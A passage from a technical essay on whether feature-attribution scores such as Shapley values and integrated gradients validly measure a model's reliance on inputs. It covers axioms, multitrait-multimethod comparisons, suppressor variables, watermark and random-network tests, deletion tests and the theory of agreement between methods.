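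An axiom can also be a coherence condition, which a score has to satisfy before anyone considers other evidence for it. The probabilities of rain and no rain have to add up to 1, but a forecaster who gives 50% for each every day meets this condition while knowing nothing about the weather. Dummy is a reasonable coherence condition for reliance, because a model can't rely on a postcode that never affects its output. Completeness is not a reasonable one, because two grounds for refusal may each be sufficient, and the model's reliance on them then need not add up to the change in output. Implementation invariance conflicts with the construct if reliance depends on the model's internal steps, because it requires the same scores for models that compute the same function in different ways.

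An axiom is therefore relevant to validity when the meaning of the construct implies it, and it serves mainly as evidence against scores that violate it. Cronbach and Meehl similarly say that mathematical analysis of a scoring procedure "may provide important negative evidence". Their example is an empathy test that scored judges on how well they predicted other people's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical argument showed that the scores depended on several of the judge's general attributes, so they couldn't be evidence of an ability to read particular people. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem similarly rules out attribution scores as evidence about small changes.

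### When agreement between methods counts

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and arranging the correlations in a table. Suppose an auditor studies 50 lenders' models. The auditor estimates how much each relies on postcode and on income, first from the average size of the Shapley scores and then by patching internal activity from one application's run into another's. The correlations across the 50 models might be as follows:

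| | Shapley, postcode | Shapley, income | Patching, postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, income | 0.35 | | |
| Patching, postcode | 0.70 | 0.15 | |
| Patching, income | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The figures 0.70 and 0.65 are correlations between different methods measuring the same trait. If these are high, the methods have *convergent validity*. The figures 0.35 and 0.30 are correlations between different traits measured by the same method, and 0.15 and 0.10 are between different traits measured by different methods. If these four are low, the methods have *discriminant validity*, meaning they can tell the traits apart. *Mechanistic Validity*, an online framework for evaluating claims about how networks work internally, explains that the same-trait correlations should be the highest and those that share neither trait nor method the lowest.

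Now suppose that the correlation between the two Shapley scores were 0.85 instead of 0.35. A model's Shapley score for postcode would then predict its Shapley score for income better than its patching score for postcode. One possible cause is a baseline unlike any real applicant, which might make some models' outputs erratic and inflate all their Shapley scores.

Completeness can by itself produce a negative correlation between two inputs' scores. If each model uses only postcode and income, and the gap between output and baseline output is always 0.4, then the signed score for income is 0.4 minus the score for postcode. Across any models whose scores differ, the two scores have a correlation of exactly −1, even if some of the models depend heavily on both.

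High agreement between methods on the same trait doesn't establish validity if the methods share an assumption. Suppose each of two methods wrongly finds reliance on postcodes in one in five models that don't use them. If their errors are independent, both methods will be wrong about one in 25 of these models. If the errors come from a baseline that both methods use, both may be wrong about the same one in five, and the second method then provides no extra evidence.

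Two programs that estimate the same Shapley values should agree, so their agreement is evidence only that the programs work. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value have different formulas, but they often use the same baseline and agree automatically on additive models. Patching adds evidence from inside the network, but it also needs replacement values, and taking these from the Shapley baseline makes the evidence less independent of the Shapley scores.

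### How interpretability researchers have taken this up

Mechanistic Validity applies these ideas to claims that a component of a network performs a particular computation, and it separates five kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether the named thing is a coherent entity, and measurement validity concerns whether the number attached to it is trustworthy. Internal validity concerns causes, external validity concerns how far a result extends, and interpretive validity concerns the wording of the conclusion. The framework gives a claim several verdicts instead of one overall score, and treats the claim as only as strong as its weakest kind of support.

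Mechanistic Validity uses the *induction head*, a component that helps a language model continue a repeated sequence, as its example of a good construct. The paper connects this construct to a pattern of attention, another component in an earlier layer, a behaviour and a sudden change during training, and researchers can test each connection separately. A circuit connected only to the behaviour that researchers used to find it is merely a redescription of the data.

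The framework also requires researchers to choose a metric, a threshold and a dataset before they collect evidence. For the postcode, they might agree to withdraw the claim if patching moves the output by an average of less than two percentage points across 500 new applications. Without such a condition, they could explain away any result, for example by attributing a weak effect to a mechanism that is spread across the network.

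The framework measures convergence between two methods by dividing the number of components both find by the number found by at least one. Its worked example starts with a real circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, which identifies which of two people named in a sentence receives something. A hypothetical second method, which uses only the network's weights, finds 24 heads, 20 of them in the original circuit. Together the methods find 30 heads, so the overlap is 20/30, or 0.67. Under the framework, an overlap above 0.6 is strong if the methods are independent.

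This threshold is a rule of thumb, but an overlap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The model has 144 heads, and two random sets of 26 and 24 would share about four. But both methods might pick out the same 20 heads for every other task, so the overlap doesn't replace Campbell and Fiske's comparison between traits.

The framework can organise evidence about a construct once researchers have named one. Researchers who develop explanation methods often don't name one, according to Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026). Their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, argues that the field has no agreed definition even of an explanation, and no standard formal definition of feature-based explanations.

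One survey used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 22 of 25 spot checks. That 12% error rate is about as large as the share of papers found to have a formal definition, so the true share could be roughly double, but most papers would still lack one.

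They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. People most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (18) or because it was popular (16), and only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either hadn't evaluated whether it was faithful to the model or had assumed that it was.

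Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found enthusiasm among users who misunderstood their tools. Some of the benefits may still be real, because a debugging heuristic can be useful without a well-defined construct.

In their proposed checklist for papers, they recommend making claims that an experiment could refute, and they list "axiomatic claims with no evidence" as the corresponding mistake. They argue that explanation methods lack a clear measure of progress, whereas deep learning had predictive accuracy. This is their response to the suggestion that definitions will emerge from work on methods, as theory has followed practice in deep learning.

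### If the construct is only the procedure

A defender of attribution scores could reject the demand for a separate construct. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a scientific concept is synonymous with the operations used to measure it, a view called operationalism. On this view, "importance" can mean whatever the Shapley formula returns for a stated model, baseline and value function.

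This is equivalent to treating the axioms as a definition, and it still allows some practical uses. For example, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' index can still predict errors. Cronbach and Meehl likewise accept that a test's correlation with sweating palms is enough by itself to justify using the test to predict sweating palms. Evidence about the construct becomes necessary when someone says that the test measures anxiety.

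But an operationalist can no longer say that two methods give conflicting scores for importance. Scores from two baselines come from different operations, so they measure different constructs. This removes the conflict between integrated gradients and the Shapley value over the bicycle workshop, but then neither method's scores can be used to confirm the other's. The correlation of 0.70 in the auditor's table would be a relation between two separate quantities, not evidence that both methods detect reliance on postcodes.

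Operationalism also gives no basis for drawing conclusions from a score about situations outside the procedure that produced it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, although they measure them by entirely different operations, because a theory connects the two. They also note that defining hunger as the time since an animal last ate ignores the energy it has used since then.

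Similarly, under operationalism the bank's analyst could still truthfully say that the postcode had the largest Shapley score, but this wouldn't imply that the applicant would have been treated differently at another address, or that the network used the postcode in reaching its decision. To claim either, the analyst needs a construct that goes beyond the scoring procedure, and evidence that the score measures it.

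## Testing scores against known answers, random networks and other methods

An attribution score can support a claim about more than its own formula only if researchers test it in ways it could fail. The most direct test is to calculate scores in a case where the right answer is already known. Researchers can construct such cases from artificial data, but they first have to decide what makes an answer right.

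### A feature that contains only noise

Suppose one sensor records a signal mixed with noise, and a second sensor nearby records only the noise. The signal is always 1 or −1, and a model has to recover it from the two readings:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

If $x_1$ is a signal plus noise and $x_2$ is that noise alone, the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. At the input (3, 2) it returns 1. With baseline (0, 0), the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give 3 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$, as the axioms require for an additive model. Yet $x_2$ alone gives no information about the signal. At (2, 3), where the signal is −1, the scores are 2 and −3, so the noise gets the larger score in absolute value.

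Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it helps a model remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. If normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will use age to adjust the reading, and age will get a non-zero score. A doctor who concludes from this score that the disease is related to age will be wrong.

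Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of methods do in a more general version, where the noise in the two readings is correlated but not identical. SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and plain gradients all give $x_2$ a non-zero score. (The formula they print for integrated gradients is wrong for a linear model, where the score is simply the weight times the distance from the baseline, but their conclusion still holds.)

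A few methods do give $x_2$ zero, and all of them use statistics from the training data. One is a Shapley value whose value function adds up, for the features present, each feature's weight in the model times its correlation with the target. Since $x_2$ has no correlation with the target, it is a dummy in this game. Shapley's theorem applies equally to the game in which researchers retrain the model for every subset of features, but there $x_2$ gets credit again, because adding it to $x_1$ improves the predictions.

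### Does the model use the noise?

A defender of the scores can reply that the model does use $x_2$. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature with no statistical relation to the target should not count as important, even if it influences the model's decision. But if we want to measure that influence, −2 is a good score, because setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, so its actual value lowers the output by 2. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines its known answers by such interventions. A score of zero for $x_2$ would be wrong by that standard, though it is the only correct score by the 2021 paper's standard.

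Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but doubt that "using a feature" is a clear notion. In the sensor example, the output is statistically independent of $x_2$. If the noise changed, both readings would change together and the output would stay the same.

| Question about $x_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does editing this reading alone change the output? | Yes |
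| Does a change in the noise itself change the output? | No |
| Does this reading alone help to predict the signal? | No |
| Does it help when combined with $x_1$? | Yes |

The difference matters to an auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The score alone doesn't show whether the model is exploiting a link between sex and job performance in its training data or correcting another input, such as a test that underrates women, so that its output does not vary with sex.

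Chen and colleagues, who distinguished scores true to the model from scores true to the data, suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. In the sensor example, these are the signal and the noise. The rewritten model is just the signal, so at (3, 2) the signal scores 1 and the noise scores 0. The axioms and the output are the same as before, but the features are different. Rewriting a model this way requires knowing its underlying factors, which can be difficult.

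Haufe and colleagues propose a *statistical association property*: a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature has a statistical association with the target. This rules out credit for suppressors, but it is too strict as a general rule. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither feature alone says anything about the target, though together they determine it. The rule would give both of them zero. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make this objection to judging features one at a time. (Their printed example uses 0 and 1 instead, and then each feature does carry some information by itself.)

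Their own remedy starts from the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified model, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. We would expect a reading of 133 from a patient without diabetes who ate 120 units, or from a patient with diabetes who ate 20. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes a less likely explanation of a high reading, and Shapley values based on the observed data give the breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against the disease.

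Martin and Haufe keep Shapley's weights but treat the other features as set by intervention. Setting the glucose reading by hand would break its link with diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The method still gives credit to the product of two features. But it requires knowing what causes what in the data, and it doesn't satisfy completeness. The scores need not add up to the full change in the prediction, because the glucose score averages a prediction that ignores breakfast with one that takes it into account.

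Haufe and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers usually invent a method first and look for uses afterwards. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, state formally what would count as a correct answer, and only then design a method and test it. They accept that axioms such as dummy "encode meaningful sanity checks", but say these checks don't define a correct explanation. The sensor example supports this point, because −2 is correct for one of the questions in the table and badly misleading for another.

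### A watermark on cats and dogs

Tests on real images are harder to design because nobody knows exactly what a trained network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, partly solved this problem by controlling the training data. They took 4,800 images each of cats and dogs and trained networks to tell them apart under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the picture in 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the second, it appeared on half of each. In the third, there were no watermarks.

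Clark and colleagues found that the networks in the first group learned to rely on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these networks scored 0.92 on images like their training data but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group's performance hardly depended on the watermark.

If attribution scores reveal what a network has learned, the watermark should score much higher in the first group than in the second. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. For each test image, with and without the watermark, they divided the average score in the watermark's position by the average score over the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, however they had trained the network. Depending on the method and the groups compared, the watermark's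 presence explained 42% to 72% of the variation in this ratio, while the network's group explained only 2% to 3%.

The watermark received the highest scores in networks trained without watermarks. These scores may be correct, since an unfamiliar mark can disturb a network, and these networks' performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark. But this doesn't explain why the first two groups had such similar scores. Part of the reason may be that the scores were taken as absolute values. A network that associates the watermark with dogs should respond to it in a consistent direction, and taking absolute values removes any such difference between the groups.

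An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced maps that looked much like the attribution maps. Clark and colleagues also recoded the images so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. Performance was about the same, but the watermark now *lowered* the ratio for the version of SHAP and for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. With integrated gradients, it lowered the ratio for the two groups trained on images with watermarks. A baseline of zero could explain the integrated gradients result, because the method multiplies each average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. When white is recorded as 0 instead of 1, white pixels are at the baseline and their scores are zero.

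In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. For four of the five methods, the brightness of the test image again mattered far more than what the network had learned about brightness.

These results weaken a well-known example that researchers took as a sign that attribution can expose what a network has learned. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation on a classifier of horse images, and the scores highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. The classifier did use the watermark as a shortcut, but the watermark might also have scored highly in a network that didn't rely on it.

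### Scores from random networks

Researchers can also calculate scores for a network that has learned nothing. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and checking whether the attribution map changes. They also trained a network on shuffled labels as a related test. Two methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, produced much the same maps after the weights were randomized, so they could hardly be explaining what the network had learned. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass.

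Researchers still use the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of an image classifier and rates a method higher the less its new maps resemble the originals, though it notes that others have found shortcomings in such tests. One reason for caution is that even a perfectly accurate method may produce maps with some similarity before and after randomisation. Take a network that computes a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, with a black image as the baseline. Each pixel's Shapley value is its weight times its brightness. With random weights, the scores change and are exactly right for the new network, but black pixels still score zero, so the outline of a bright object on a dark background remains visible.

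*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea beyond attribution. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" regions because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for those that would appear significant by chance.

The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity, also predicted whether a review was positive better than chance. Neither result is an attribution score, so the experiment doesn't show that Shapley values fail in this way. The correlations also probably wouldn't survive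 a correction for multiple comparisons.

A more informative experiment compares probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. The words themselves carry much of the information about sentiment, and enough of it survives random layers for a probe to find it. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random copies.

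The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected multiple comparisons.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as they did for the small XOR network.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: the researcher measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another.

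The probes illustrate the last failure. They measure whether sentiment can be read from the network's activity, but researchers may report that the network *computes* sentiment. Reporting an exact Shapley value as a description of reasoning can be the same mistake.

The proposed controls are cheap for a network that researchers can run themselves. They can randomise all the weights or only one block, shuffle the labels, rotate the internal representation, or use a copy saved partway through training. They then apply the same analysis to $B$ such controls and calculate

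$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper calls a comparison with random networks "a low bar" and recommends that researchers also report their uncertainty and say which alternative explanations remain.

For attribution, the paper suggests comparing how well scores correlate with the effects of interventions in trained and random networks. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 in both. The test then gives no evidence that the trained network has learned anything the random ones lack, but the scores may be equally accurate in both cases, since an accurate method should work on either kind of network. Random networks are therefore a suitable control for claims about what training produced, but a less suitable one for claims that a method accurately measures the effects of inputs.

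### Removing the highest-scoring features

The most common test of attribution on trained networks is to remove features in order of their scores and measure how the output or accuracy changes. If the scores are good, removing the highest-scoring features first should do more damage than removing the lowest-scoring ones first. An insertion test instead starts from something like a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring features first.

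Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that altered images look unnatural, and the objection still applies. Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours looks more natural than blacking them out but may leave enough information to identify the object. Some researchers retrain the network on images with the features removed, so that the gaps are familiar to it. But that produces a different network, whose accuracy depends on what it can learn from the remaining pixels, and the original network may not have used that information.

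Deletion tests can rest on the same assumption as the scores they are meant to check. Haufe and colleagues point out that removing the noise reading from the sensor model worsens its predictions, so any method that gives that reading a high score does well on the test. The test can't show that the reading is unrelated to the signal.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, tried to test the removal procedure itself. They compared three ways of replacing features: setting them to zero, filling them in from their neighbours, and, in a new method, copying values from an adversarial version of the input. That version is changed slightly, in a direction that increases the network's error. They used the three procedures to rank attribution methods on images, two representations of audio, and three kinds of features in recordings of brain activity.

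Which method came first depended heavily on the procedure. Integrated gradients, in its signed or absolute-value form, came first in three of the six settings when Hsieh and colleagues set features to zero, but in none when they used the new adversarial replacement. In every setting, the winner under the new procedure differed from the winner under each of the older ones. A report that integrated gradients passed a deletion test may therefore mainly reflect the choice of replacement.

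Whether the new procedure is better is less clear. In one check, Hsieh and colleagues rank the features at random and interpret any difference in damage between removing "high" and "low" features as bias in the procedure. But both groups are random sets of the same size, so the average damage is equal for *any* replacement values, however unnatural, and a gap mostly indicates that the experiment used too few random orders. Another check compares how attribution methods rank when high-scoring features are removed first with how they rank when low-scoring features are removed first. The new procedure gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings, though Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent procedure can still be biased. The procedure might also favour attribution methods that use gradients, since its adversarial values come from the network's gradients.

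Good results on such tests don't guarantee that the scores will help anyone. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they treat absent features. The average deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.11 with a baseline of zero and 0.19 with a baseline of average values, with standard errors of roughly 0.1. They then collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the eight versions made the reviewers more accurate, but the explanations made them more confident. Standard measures such as deletion scores poorly predicted which explanations people found clear or felt confident using.

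### Whether practical methods obey their axioms

A uniqueness theorem applies to an exact formula, but users run programs that approximate it. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on generated images containing a patch that should score zero. They started with random noise and used the network to design two patches. The first raised the network's output for one class, such as "dog". The second raised the output for a different class but left the "dog" output unchanged, whether or not the first patch was present. An explanation of the "dog" output should therefore give the second patch a score of zero.

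They generated 1,000 such images and compared the scores inside the second patch with the total. Extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, did best with 0.047. Integrated gradients got 0.534 and Deep SHAP 1.03. Deep SHAP's figure is above 1, so the measure is not a simple share of the credit, but integrated gradients and Deep SHAP both gave substantial credit to a patch whose removal changes nothing.

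This looks like a violation of the dummy axiom, but for integrated gradients it need not be one. The second patch has no effect when it is wholly present or wholly absent. Integrated gradients also depends on what happens when the patch is half-faded. Consider the model

$$F = x_1 + x_1x_2(1 - x_2)$$

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). If $x_2$ is either 0 or 1, it has no effect on the output, so its Shapley value is 0. In between it does have an effect, and integrated gradients gives it −1/6 and gives $x_1$ 7/6. Both methods obey their own dummy axiom here, because the two versions of the axiom apply to different sets of inputs.

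The result for Deep SHAP is harder to defend, since exact Shapley values for the two patches would give the second one zero. But Deep SHAP scores pixels, and a patch that has no effect as a whole can contain pixels that have an effect when only some of them are present. The experiment is therefore better evidence that users might misread the scores than that the programs break an axiom. Someone who sees a bright patch on an attribution map will probably assume that removing it would change the output.

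Later work has added more routine checks. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a network to predict Shapley values faster than KernelSHAP can calculate them, then compared the two methods' results. With a baseline of zero, the two agreed on the top feature about 90% of the time. *XU-RS* (2026), which uses attribution to explain a measure of uncertainty in language models, repeats its calculations with different random seeds and sample sizes. For integrated gradients, it also uses higher numerical precision and more points along the path. Another check is whether the reference prompt has the same uncertainty under the modified settings used for attribution as under normal processing. If it doesn't, the scores don't explain the difference the researchers are interested in, even if they are calculated correctly.

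Completeness requires the scores from integrated gradients to add up to the change in output, so if they don't, the calculation contains an error. The scores can add up and still be wrong, because errors in two features can cancel.

### When methods agree because of their axioms

Agreement between attribution methods, which researchers often find reassuring, is weaker evidence of construct validity when the methods satisfy the same axioms, because such methods are not fully independent. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that they must nearly agree when a model is nearly linear.

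Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity and are also stable, meaning that a small change in the model's output everywhere can change the scores only slightly. The argument takes four steps:

1. Near the input, write a smooth model as a constant, plus a linear function, plus a remainder $R$ that captures the curvature.
2. By linearity, the scores for the model are the sum of the scores for these pieces.
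3. Completeness and dummy determine the scores for the first two pieces. The constant contributes nothing, and each feature in the linear function gets its slope times its distance from the baseline.
4. If the model has little curvature, $R$ is small everywhere, so by stability its scores are small too.

In symbols, with $d$ features that range from 0 to 1,

$$\phi(F) = \nabla F(x) \odot (x - x') + \phi(R), \qquad \|\phi(R)\| \leq \frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

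Here $\nabla F(x)$ is the list of slopes at the input, $\odot$ multiplies two lists feature by feature, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature and $L$ measures how stable the method is. When the baseline is zero, the first term is the score from a simple method called gradient times input.

For $F = x_1 + x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), gradient times input gives each feature 1.1, while the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give 1.05. Without the $0.1x_1x_2$ term, all three methods would give each feature 1.

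The Shapley value with a single baseline is stable because it averages differences between outputs, but integrated gradients is not stable in general. The function $0.001\sin(10{,}000(x_1 - x_2))$ stays within 0.001 of zero, yet its slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 10 and −10, and so are its scores. Adding this function to a model would change the output by at most 0.001 but shift the two scores by 10 and −10. The theorem therefore doesn't cover integrated gradients as a general method. For a model with little curvature, we can reach a similar conclusion directly, because the slopes barely change between the baseline and the input.

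The bound is less informative for large networks. It grows with the number of features, so for an image with 10,000 pixels it is small only if the curvature is tiny. A ReLU network has kinks, where the curvature isn't defined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest approximating such a network with smooth functions, but the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the approximation improves, and the bound grows with it. The theorem guarantees agreement for nearly linear models but doesn't show that we should expect it for every network.

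One paper concludes that completeness and dummy are too restrictive, and keeps only linearity. Its method first chooses scores for very simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then builds up the scores for other models by addition. Different scores for the simple models lead to different attribution methods, several of which already exist. This makes the need for a choice explicit, but someone still has to justify the scores chosen.

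Shared axioms don't guarantee that methods agree. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that their eight versions of the Shapley value fell into families according to how they fill in absent features, and the version with a baseline of zero agreed poorly with those that draw values from the data. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a similar contrast between methods that score the internal components of language models. Its test measures how well the highest-scoring components reproduce the model's behaviour. On four grammar tasks, integrated gradients scored between 1.10 and 1.27 and gradient times input between 1.10 and 1.26. On four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while gradient times input scored 0.14 on every one. A researcher who had compared the two methods only on grammar could easily have taken their agreement as confirmation of both.
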